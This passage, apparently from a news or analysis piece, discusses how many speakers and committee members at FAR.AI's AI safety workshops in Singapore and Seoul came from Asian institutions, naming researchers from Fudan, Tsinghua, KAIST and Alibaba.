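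The Singapore workshop had already brought in more people from Asia. Kumaraguru, a professor at IIIT Hyderabad in India, was on its committee, and Tianwei Zhang spoke about work by Singapore's AI safety institute. FAR.AI does not list employers for most of the lightning-talk speakers there, so a proper count isn't possible.

Both members of the Seoul committee were academics at Asian universities, Lee at KAIST in South Korea and Pan at Fudan in Shanghai. Three of the 26 speakers and panellists whom FAR.AI names in its recap came from Chinese institutions: Changyi Li of Fudan, Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University and Jiayu Shen of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Only one, Kim, came from a South Korean institution. Most of the others worked in North America or Europe, and ICML had brought many researchers from both regions to Seoul that week.

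Some of the Asian participants had spoken at earlier workshops. Lee gave a lightning talk in Santa Cruz in 2024, and Dong gave one in Singapore in 2025. South Korean researchers may have been far more common in the Seoul audience than among the speakers, since a one-day meeting costs local residents little to attend.
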